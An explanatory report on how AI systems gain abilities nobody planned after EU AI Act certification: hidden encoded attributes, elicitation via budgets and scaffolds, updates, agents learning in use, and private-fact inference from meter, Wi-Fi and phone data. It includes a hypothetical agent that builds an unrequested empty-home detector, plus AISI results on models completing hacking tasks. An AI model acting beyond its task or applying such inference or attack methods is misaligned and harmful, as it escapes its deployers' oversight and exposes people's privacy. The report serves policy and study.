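# Unplanned abilities in deployed AI systems and what they mean for earlier certification

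## What does a certificate say about an AI system, and how can a new ability undermine it?

In some fields, an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to pass an assessment before a company may sell it, and in the European Union many more systems soon will. An assessor, who may work for the company itself, checks the system against a list of requirements and records the result on a given date. Customers then use the system for years, and in that time somebody may discover that it can do something its designers never intended and the assessor never examined. For example, a model that an electricity company bought to forecast demand might also reveal which households are empty. The system may still do its original job well, but it is less clear how much the earlier assessment is worth and whether the law should still treat the system the same way.

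### What a certificate covers

In the narrow legal sense, a "certificate" is a document issued by an outside testing body. More loosely, it is any formal finding that a system met set requirements on a given date, including a finding by the company that built it. The loose sense is more useful for AI because companies in the EU will make many of these findings about their own systems. The AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI in all member states, uses the term "conformity assessment" for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements, according to the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*.

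A certification finding applies to a particular version of a system, offered for a particular purpose, and rests on particular tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the details a tester should record. These include the system's name and version, where possible its architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training), and whether it has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a special task. They also include the test conditions, such as the settings, the tools the system could use, the computing hardware and any limit on the number of queries. A result obtained without a search engine and on a small budget may not hold for a customer who supplies a search engine and pays for more computing.

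The tests also have to resemble the task being assessed. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only Yuan vases, his score is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. For AI, they stress that tests should match the conditions of use. A model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on a good number of them. So an assessor who tests a system for one purpose learns little about what it would do when used for another.

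In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) object to certifying robots, drones and other AI with a physical body only once. They argue that judging such a machine at a single moment, under a few conditions fixed beforehand, suits equipment that stays the same but fails for equipment that keeps learning. That seems right, but even a system that never changes can turn out to have abilities its tests did not cover.

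### Who issues it, and what the regulatory class does

A system's regulatory class is the legal category that determines which duties apply to it. The most important class in the AI Act is "high-risk", which brings requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text still open to revision, explain that a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, or is intended as a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside assessment. The second is that its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European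 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks, but regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems, by their capabilities.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides which class the system belongs to, under the supervision of national authorities. The provider often does the conformity assessment too. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the 2024 wording of a rule that lawmakers have since amended, sets out who must do this assessment. For biometric systems, a provider that has applied the official technical standards in full may either check its own work or use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the task. If those standards are missing, or the provider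 has followed only some of them, it must use a notified body. For the other seven headings of Annex III, the provider checks its own work without an outside body. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law. So for most of the listed uses, the company responsible for finding unplanned abilities has the best access to the system but also a commercial reason not to search thoroughly.

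Few certificates of this kind exist yet. The duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that postponed both dates, notes that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their assessment arrangements.

### A hypothetical electricity supplier

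The following case is hypothetical. An electricity supplier buys a model that works on smart-meter readings, the records of household consumption that digital meters send in at short intervals. The provider offers the model for two jobs, forecasting demand and finding faults in meters and local lines. An assessor measures the error of the forecasts and the share of known faults that the model catches, finds both acceptable, and signs. Two years later an analyst at the supplier sorts households by the model's outputs, hoping to improve the forecasts. The groups turn out to line up with something else: whether customers are away, ill at home or out of work. Nobody built the model to show this, and no test in the assessment touched on it. (How much real meter readings disclose is a matter for measurement, and nothing in the story settles it.)

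The model's initial risk class depends on details unrelated to privacy. In its draft, the European Commission puts demand forecasting for the grid outside the high-risk class because other systems handle the core safety functions. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them so that staff can investigate or engineers can improve the grid later. The high-risk class also requires that a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. If the faults in the hypothetical case go onto a repair crew's list, the model starts outside the high-risk class, and its certificate is a voluntary one that the supplier asked for when it bought the product.

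### Purpose, ability and use

People often confuse a system's intended purpose, its abilities and its use. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An ability, or capability, is something the system can do under some achievable conditions of use, whether or not anyone has yet asked it to. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model has a will. Use is what people do with the system in practice, and it is mostly decided by the deployer, the organisation that runs the system.

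In the electricity case, the system's purpose is forecasting and fault-finding. It can also show who is away, but nobody currently uses this ability. The use changes if the supplier's sales department starts using it to time its calls, and the purpose also changes if the provider advertises "occupancy insights" in next year's brochure. Both changes could happen without any change to the system's parameters.

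An AI system built for one purpose may also be able to do something very different. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers took an AI system for drug discovery and set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead. It returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. The ability that helps the system avoid toxic molecules also helps it find them, but someone testing it for drug discovery would have had no reason to check for the second use.

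European law classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. For the uses in Annex III, the European Commission calls the intended purpose the only relevant determinant, subject to an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, and it expects the provider to settle the matter before the system goes on sale. This is why two fault detectors with the same ability can be classified differently. A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the purpose. Ability can still matter, though. If a provider presents its product as good for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and easy to foresee. That rule has little application to a forecasting tool whose manual defines its uses narrowly.

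### Latent and acquired abilities

An unplanned ability is one that the designers did not intend and the assessment did not cover. It is latent if the system already had it at the time of the assessment and somebody found it later, and acquired if the system gained it afterwards through an update, learning in service, new tools or new data. The electricity model's ability is latent if the analyst had the same model and the same kind of readings as the assessor. It would be acquired if the supplier had since gone from one reading a day to one a minute and the pattern appeared only in the finer data.

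What we can fairly expect of an assessor depends on whether the ability was latent or acquired. If it was latent, the certificate was incomplete when it was signed, and more searching might have helped. If the system acquired the ability later, the certificate was accurate at first but went out of date, and the assessor could at most have predicted the change or set limits on it.

The concern became prominent in work on the largest general-purpose models, where Anderljung and colleagues named it the "unexpected capabilities problem" in 2023: dangerous abilities can appear without warning and can go unnoticed both during development and after release. They were concerned with large-scale threats to public safety, such as help with biological weapons, and their definition excluded narrow models like the electricity forecaster.

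A model can surprise people even when its parameters are fixed. Harding and Sharadin identify a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, with a single function, p<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the parameters. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, as a guide to which should come next. Everything else belongs to the background conditions: the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the hidden instructions that a company puts before the user's message, the filters and the plug-ins. Fixing θ fixes the function, but people still don't know what it returns for inputs that nobody has tried, and there are too many inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> different inputs of just ten tokens.

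Some inputs that testers didn't try draw out more of a model's abilities than the ones they used. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users kept finding ways to get more out of models after release, and that one of the most effective was to ask the model to reason step by step. Getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training, is called elicitation. The electricity model takes no prompts, and its unexpected ability was discovered differently. The pattern had been in its outputs from the start, and the analyst was the first person to compare them with facts about the customers.

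Tools make the line between latent and acquired abilities harder to draw. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, who can do more or less depending on the tools available. Suppose a supplier connects an old model to a search engine, and it can now find out where a customer works. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model hasn't gained an ability, because it is the same function as before and only the background has changed. But the high-risk rules apply to systems, and a buyer runs a system with its tools and data feeds attached, so it makes more sense for certificates to assess the whole system. The new connection then gives the system an acquired ability, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

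### Faults, lost accuracy and unwanted tendencies

Most things that can go wrong with a certified system after sale are not new abilities. One is a fault, where the system fails at something it should do. Faults can also stay hidden for a long time. Anderljung and colleagues mention one such weakness in GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. Years after its release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction in a way that nobody had documented.

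For models that learn from data, even a fault takes more than one error to establish. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) points out that such models will make occasional mistakes, so engineers should measure a failure rate and not call a model buggy over a single error. Claims that a model has a new ability need the same caution. If the electricity model's output dipped in the week when one customer was in hospital, that would be a coincidence until somebody had checked a few thousand households. The 2022 paper uses "capability" for a specification of the behaviour that engineers expect from a model, which would make an unplanned capability close to a contradiction in terms. Regulators need the broader meaning, which is whatever a system can do.

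A new ability is different from drift, the gradual change that makes a model less accurate. As customers install heat pumps and solar panels, consumption stops resembling the data the model learned from, and the forecasts get worse. Drift also threatens the certificate, but a supplier can detect it by regularly comparing forecasts with actual demand. A supplier that monitors only this error rate will miss a new ability, because the forecasts can stay as accurate as before even when someone can use them to tell who is ill.

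The hardest distinction is between an ability and a tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts it informally: capabilities are what a system can do, and propensities are what it tends to do. The two call for different measurements. In the usual models of ability, the chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task, for instance as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>),

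so that more ability never hurts. With a tendency such as risk aversion, a task may call for some but not too much. The battery therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, b<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>u</sub>, and estimates from the answers where on the scale a given system sits. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests on four such dimensions, among them risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar abilities performed differently on tasks, and the differences in their tendencies predicted how.

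In certification, evidence about a system's ability to do something is weak evidence about its tendency to do it, and vice versa. Suppose the supplier adds a chatbot with access to the model's outputs. The chatbot may be able to work out that a customer has lost a job but have no tendency to mention it unasked. Even if it never raises the subject in testing, it may still be able to answer when an employee asks.

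### Has the system changed, and has its class?

After the analyst's discovery, the supplier has to work out whether the system has changed and whether its class has changed. These questions are easy to confuse because a company that retrains a model and sells it for a new purpose changes both at once, but they can have different answers. Retraining the electricity model on last winter's readings changes the system but probably not its class. If the supplier instead advertises the model to insurers as a way to spot illness, the purpose changes, and perhaps the class, even though the parameters stay the same.

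According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires a system that has already been through a conformity assessment to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". The exception is a change to a system that continues to learn, if the provider planned the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. A change of intended purpose can also bring a system into the high-risk class. The analyst's discovery lets the supplier tell which of its customers are ill, but it does not obviously count as either kind of change, because the parameters, meters and manual are the same as when the assessor signed off.

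## By what routes does a system come to have an ability nobody planned?

The analyst's discovery changed only what the electricity supplier knew. Other unplanned abilities appear because somebody changes the model's parameters, or changes the prompts, tools, data feeds or neighbouring systems it works with. There are five common routes, and real cases often combine them.

### Training for one target encodes another

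A model trained to predict one thing often has to work out something else on the way. Take 100 households, ten of which are away today. An empty home uses 2 kWh a day and an occupied one uses 10. Eight of the ten empty homes will still be empty tomorrow, and two of the other 90 households will leave, so ten homes will be empty again. A forecaster that ignores absence does best by predicting the average, 9.2 kWh, for everyone. Its mean squared error is

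0.1 × (2 − 9.2)<sup>2</sup> + 0.9 × (10 − 9.2)<sup>2</sup> = 5.76.

A forecaster that treats today's empty homes separately can predict 3.6 kWh for them (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) and about 9.8 kWh for the rest, which lowers its error to about 2.3. Training favours whatever lowers the error, so it pushes the model towards an internal quantity that separates empty homes from occupied ones, even though the training data contain no label for "away". In this toy case, the forecasts alone are enough to identify the homes that are empty today, because only those homes get forecasts below 6 kWh.

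A model can also carry information about a private fact that is not useful for its task. A sick note has no effect on electricity demand, but the illness behind it does, because ill people stay at home and heat the house during the day. A model that tracks daytime heating to predict demand therefore carries some information about who has a sick note.

In a real network this information is usually spread over hundreds of internal numbers, the activations. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations, often of the form

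P(away) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>),

where h is the list of activations for one household, and w and b are numbers that the researcher fits. The researcher runs the finished model on a few thousand households whose occupancy is known, records h for each, fits w and b on some of them and scores the probe on the rest. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The score needs a baseline: in the toy case, answering "at home" every time is right 90% of the time, so a probe with 91% accuracy has found almost nothing.

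Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed that a network can learn private information almost unrelated to its task. They trained a small network to tell men from women in about 23,000 photographs of faces, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the network's last internal layer. The second classifier was right 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common group. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so knowing race would have been little help in predicting gender. The result barely changed when they trained the network on faces of a single race. They conjecture that varied training data lead a network to learn general features that are useful for many other tasks.

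Race may be visible in the photographs anyway, which raises the question of whether the model adds anything. In another experiment, they reused the trained networks to build classifiers for the private fact from a small sample, and compared them with classifiers trained from scratch on the same sample. For identifying people from their faces, the reused network was 7 to 15 percentage points better. For estimating patients' ages from medical records, the difference was between −1.2 and +0.4 points. So the model seems to add something for the faces, but not for the medical records, where the private fact could already be inferred from the data.

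Removing such a fact is difficult. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network to hide race, their classifier still recovered it 53% of the time. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, took a language model that summarises hospital stays and trained it to hide the patient's recorded race from probes of one internal vector, the one at the end of the prompt. The probes' accuracy fell towards 20%, the chance level for five equally common groups, but race remained much easier to recover from the average of all the prompt's vectors. A hospital that passes such a vector to a search or monitoring tool would have to check that exact vector.

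A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it may be left over from earlier processing. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image model that counts simple shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations for parts of the image that contained a shape. Yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes could read little there.

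*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a language model that answers "true" or "false". Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 13% to 27% for features that mattered to both the probe and the model, and 1% for random features.

A successful probe is enough to show that anyone with the activations could find out who is ill, whether or not the forecast depends on that information, but it is weak evidence that the system treats ill people differently. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) tested this in recommender systems in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*. Training a system so that its internal features revealed less about demographics did make its recommendations to different groups more alike. But how much the features revealed was a poor guide to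 which of several systems treated the groups most alike.

On this route the ability is in the parameters from the day training ends, and after the assessment only our knowledge changes.

### Better elicitation

Suppose an electricity supplier gives its call-centre staff a chatbot that can look up one household's readings per question. An assessor asks it which homes in a street look empty, and it fails to answer. A year later an engineer raises the limit to fifty lookups to help with power cuts, and the chatbot can now answer. It gained the ability from the higher limit, without any change to the model's parameters. If an employee had instead found a prompt that worked under the old limit, only the supplier's knowledge of what the chatbot could do would have changed.

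*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain test score with the improvement, and training a model to reach the same score without it would take an estimated C′. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much on that test as using five times as much computing in training.

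Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. For example, developers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and mathematics. The further training took about 0.1% of the computing used for the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests and needed no further training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing.

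Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. The gain also depends heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that a gain can vary with the amount of computing used in training, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one.

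In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same unit to measure the gain in models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It estimated the gain at about 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. For one family of models, it could roughly separate the causes, and attributed about half the gain to the new training and half to the longer working time. A single product release can therefore change both the parameters and the surroundings.

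Newer studies measure the effect of computing time directly by giving the same model a larger token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest hacking task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models when testers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an assessor who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not do it.

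AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Thorough testing is therefore expensive, because each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. But AISI reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% without requiring any particular technical knowledge from the operator.

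Extra compute helps much less on other tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the compute budgets usual in published tests with much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of expert-level mathematics problems and by about the same on a broad exam of expert knowledge. They rose by only 0.3 points each on a software engineering test, where the usual budget was already large, and a test of medical advice, where it was small. The mathematics result rests on twelve problems and varied widely between models. AISI's explanation is that extra time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. The electricity forecaster produces its answer in one pass, so it would gain nothing from extra time.

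Elicitation sometimes uncovers an ability the model already had, but in other cases the ability belongs to the model and its scaffold together. A scaffold is a program around a model that can split up a task, call the model repeatedly and keep track of the results. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, on an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems beyond a model limited to short reasoning. In its experiments, models trained to match a scaffolded model without using a scaffold never quite did so at the same size, although larger models sometimes did.

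Changing a model's scaffold does not necessarily affect everything an assessor measures. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Gringras of six models in four deployment set-ups, which found that the scaffold had little effect on safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

### Updates

A system may gain abilities its customer didn't ask for when the vendor replaces the model inside it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor later replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's predictions change significantly. A vendor might make such a change only to rank candidates better, but the tool would also gain the newer model's other abilities. For example, it might become better at guessing a candidate's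 age or health from gaps in a CV, even if the retailer sees the same screens and settings as before.

Replacing a system's model can greatly change what the system can do, even when everything else is held fixed. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, AISI gave models from different years the same budget of 10 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models from the same two companies on six benchmarks, mostly with identical prompts, tools and budgets. The later models could solve more tasks on all six, and on three of them the improvement was clearly concentrated on the harder tasks. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but a customer who skips a few versions may see a jump even if the improvement was gradual.

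Average scores also hide losses. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Replacing a model with a newer one can therefore remove an ability that the certificate covered while adding another that nobody examined.

Small updates can also give a system unplanned abilities. Davidson and colleagues found that further training for a new skill typically costs less than 1% of the original training, so many companies besides the original developer can afford it. An update may also add functions around the model without changing its parameters. CERRE describes a provider that adds planning and outside tools to a general chat assistant. Once a company connects the assistant to its internal systems, the assistant may take on tasks that nobody deliberately deployed it to do.

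### Learning in use

Some systems change during use, without anyone releasing a new version. The simplest case is online training, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters to new data. Suppose the electricity forecaster retrains every night, and a probe for illness would be right 60% of the time in January and 85% in December. No single night made much difference, so there is no obvious date on which the system gained the ability.

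A system can also learn while its parameters stay fixed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. An agent can store memories and adjust its plans after seeing the results of its actions. An agent that keeps notes on customers might record that one has moved a payment date, now answers the phone in the mornings and has asked about a cheaper tariff. Each note is harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the customer has lost a job.

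An agent may also write its own tools. Suppose the supplier tells an agent to reduce wasted repair visits. The agent writes a short program that checks whether a household's evening consumption is flat before it sends a crew, finds that this works, and saves the program. The supplier now has a way to detect empty homes, although nobody asked for one. The agent gained this ability by adding a program to its environment, without any change to its parameters.

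*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a related experiment in which, over 72 runs, strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones without changing the weaker models' parameters. The weaker models improved substantially, especially where their errors were correctable, and the strong models typically needed only five trial evaluations to write a scaffold. An agent could plausibly add to its own abilities in the same way. But the strong models had a defined task, a test to check their work against and a single round of building, so the experiment does not show what an agent would accumulate over months in a company, where nobody scores its programs.

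### Combination

Combining two sources of data can reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose the supplier removes the names from the readings of 10,000 households and gives them to a research partner. Assume a tenth of the households are away on any given day, and that absences on widely separated dates are independent. Someone who learns from social media that a person was away on three such dates will find about 10,000 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 10 other households that also fit. With five dates, the expected number of others falls to 0.1, so the person's readings are probably identified. Real absences cluster in school holidays, so it would take more dates in practice. The second set of data makes this identification possible without any change to the forecasting model or the readings.

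Companies create an opportunity for unplanned abilities when they share embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a user or a product, with outside service providers. According to *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), they do this frequently. The paper also mentions earlier work that used people's ratings to link their identities across datasets from different fields.

Whole systems can combine as well. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

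- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses a stricter threshold for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

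The vendor of System A then releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the update lowers an 80-year-old's estimated risk from 6% to 4%, and the hospital counts anything above 5% as high-risk. System C now applies the looser threshold to this patient and may raise the alarm later, although nobody has changed System C. CERRE argues that B and C could perform worse even though A has improved, because they may be receiving scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

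CERRE's example is about lost accuracy, but the same connections can create an ability. If two patients have identical vital signs and C raises an alarm for only one of them, anyone with the alarm log can infer that A rated that patient as higher-risk. The log has become a partial record of the risk scores, which may matter if the hospital shares it with a contractor who has no access to A. An assessor who examined C alone would have had no reason to test for this. Only the connection to A has changed, not the parameters or code of C and its log.

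### Dates and witnesses

To impose a duty when a system gains a new ability, a regulator needs an event that triggers the duty and someone who can report that event. Both vary with how the system gained the ability.

| Route | Is there a dated event that a regulator could point to? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training for one target encodes another | None after the assessment, except the discovery itself | The provider, or a researcher with the activations and labelled cases; sometimes an analyst who compares outputs with facts about customers |
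| Better elicitation | Yes, if the deployer adds a tool or raises a budget and logs it; no, if a user finds a better prompt | Users, the deployer and outside testers |
| Updates | Yes, the release date, though the deployer may not hear of a change of model | The model's developer and the provider; the deployer if it repeats its own tests |
| Learning in use | Partly: saved programs and retraining runs can carry dates, but an ability may build up over many of them | The deployer, if it keeps and reads the logs; the provider only if it has access to them |
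| Combination | Yes, the day somebody links the data or connects the systems; later updates have dates, but only for the system updated | The organisation that runs the combination, such as the hospital; each vendor sees only its own part |

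## What private facts can systems infer from operational data?

The electricity supplier is invented, so its analyst's discovery is not evidence about real meter readings. Researchers have measured what real readings reveal, and they have run similar tests on Wi-Fi signals, phone records, medical images and text. Much of this is operational data, which an organisation collects to run a service.

A study of this kind may show one of three things:

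- The data contain the fact. Somebody who knew what to look for could find it there, perhaps without any model.
- A model built for the purpose can extract the fact. Researchers usually gather examples with known answers, train a model on them and test it on new cases.
- A system built for another job has come to encode or reveal the fact.

Only the last of these is an unplanned ability in the full sense. A purpose-built model shows what a determined person could do with the data. It also makes an unplanned ability more plausible, since it proves that the fact can be learned from the data. But training a model to find empty homes from meter readings does not show that a forecasting model already finds them.

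### Electricity meters

Researchers set out to infer private facts from smart-meter data before most of today's meters were installed. In 2010, Molina-Markham and colleagues showed that detailed power readings reveal a household's daily routines. In 2014, Beckel and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate household characteristics, such as the number of residents and whether they had jobs.

Much of the later work tries to split a household's total consumption into its appliances, which engineers call disaggregation. In its simplest form, the total at time t is

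total(t) = p<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub>(t) + p<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + noise,

where p<sub>1</sub> is the power of the first appliance and s<sub>1</sub>(t) is 1 when it is running and 0 when it is not. The task is to recover every s from the total alone. With a reading every second this is often easy, because a kettle shows up as a jump of 2,000 watts and a drop three minutes later. With a reading every half hour it is much harder. The kettle uses 0.1 kWh in its three minutes, and a 200-watt television uses the same amount if it is on for the whole half hour.

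*Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (2026) presents a method for estimating appliance use from half-hourly Irish smart meter readings without labelled examples. In all 24 test buildings, where separate meters had recorded the individual appliances, it was more accurate than the other methods compared. Asking a household about three appliances improved accuracy more than a deeper analysis of the signal would. The answers helped less with unusual households, because owning an appliance is a poor guide to how often people use it. So at this resolution, the readings lack some of the information an observer wants, and a supplier that also holds survey answers can infer more than one that holds only the readings.

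Some private facts are also plain enough in the data to find without a trained model. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026), which contains readings taken every 15 minutes, addresses a privacy risk from solar panels. A household's readings change on the day its panels start feeding power into the grid, so a neighbour who remembers when the panels went up could look for that date and identify the household's anonymous profile. To reduce this risk, the dataset treats a home as having panels if it sent more than 0.025 kWh back to the grid in a quarter of an hour at least ten times. Where the panels were new, it leaves out all the home's data for the year of installation.

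Deleting a year of readings hides one fact but leaves others exposed, such as when people cook. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) addresses this wider problem with a defence trained against several kinds of inference. Its tests include attacks by models designed to infer the use of a fridge, a microwave and lights.

These studies concern what the data contain or what a purpose-built model can extract. None of them tested whether a demand-forecasting model revealed who was away, ill or out of work. The analyst's discovery is plausible for absence, which changes consumption a great deal, but more speculative for illness, which would have to be told apart from holidays, night shifts and working from home.

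### Wi-Fi signals and phone records

A modern Wi-Fi router can aim its signal at a particular phone or laptop. To do this, it needs to know how the signal arrives, so the device regularly sends back short reports called beamforming feedback. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them without the network's password. A person walking through the room absorbs and reflects part of the signal, which changes the reports.

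In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether these changes identify the walker. They recorded 197 people and obtained usable feedback for 161, each of whom crossed the room 40 times at a normal pace. A neural network trained on 80% of the crossings correctly identified the walker in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% for guessing. It remained reliable when people carried a crate or walked faster, although it was trained only on normal walks.

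The network seems to recognise the person walking rather than the state of the room at a given hour. When the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room from just before each participant came in, it matched the recordings to the people who had walked before or afterwards only 2.3% of the time.

This experiment is still far from a working surveillance system. Each person took part for an hour at most, so the result does not show that the network would recognise them a month later in different shoes. The network could only match a walker to one of the 161 people it had learned, so it could not classify anyone as a stranger. When Todt and colleagues trained it on reports from one position in the room and tested it on another, its accuracy was below 5% in most cases and just over 25% in the best one.

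An attacker would also need labelled recordings. The paper suggests labelling them with the address that a person's phone transmits, then using them to recognise the same person on a day when the phone is left at home. This is a purpose-built system, because the router supplies only the signal, and somebody must record the reports, label them and train a network before the system can identify anyone. Earlier projects listed in the paper, which used beamforming feedback to detect whether a home is occupied or how fast someone is breathing, were also purpose-built.

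Less skilled observers may also be able to infer private facts. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) examines what a curious neighbour could learn from a home's encrypted wireless traffic using ordinary hardware and simple scripts. The neighbour identifies the devices, uses traffic volume to tell which are active, works out where they are and combines the results. A 2025 study with the same main title gives the example that if somebody is in the living room and the television there is downloading heavily, that person is probably watching it. Encryption does not prevent this inference because it hides the content of the traffic but not its volume.

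The best-known result on phone records comes from de Montjoye and colleagues, who found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Such records can therefore identify a person, but only to somebody who knows from another source where that person was on four occasions.

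*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) goes beyond identity to personal traits. Its tool, PRIVA-SEE, uses a language model to draw conclusions about people from their phone data, and the study asked participants how accurate these were. Of the inferences, 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health, including guesses about diagnoses, doctors' names and medication. These percentages are not accuracy rates. Some inferences were wrong, but the model's inferences were often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's. Some also concerned users' friends and family, who had not agreed to share anything. The researchers built the tool to make such inferences, but its language model is a general one, so another app that gives a similar model access to the same data might make similar inferences.

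### Shopping records and the Target story

A common example of an unplanned inference in business involves the American retailer Target. In the usual version, the company's software inferred that a teenage girl was pregnant, and Target sent her coupons for baby products before her father knew.

If Target's model did predict pregnancy, it did so by design. The AI Incident Database quotes the opening of the 2012 *New York Times* article that made the story famous. Two colleagues from the marketing department asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who had just joined Target, whether he could find out if a customer was pregnant. Pole then built a model to do it. The father and the girl might not have expected the prediction, but an assessor who read the model's specification would have seen that it was meant to predict pregnancy.

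The story about the girl is poorly sourced. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, traces it back from a *Forbes* headline to the *New York Times* article, and then to a 2010 conference talk by a Target statistician. He treats it as an example of how unsubstantiated assumptions turn into myths. A reader's comment below a copy of his article on the conference organiser's site calls the anecdote essentially debunked. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (AI Incident Database, 2020) also rejects the popular version.

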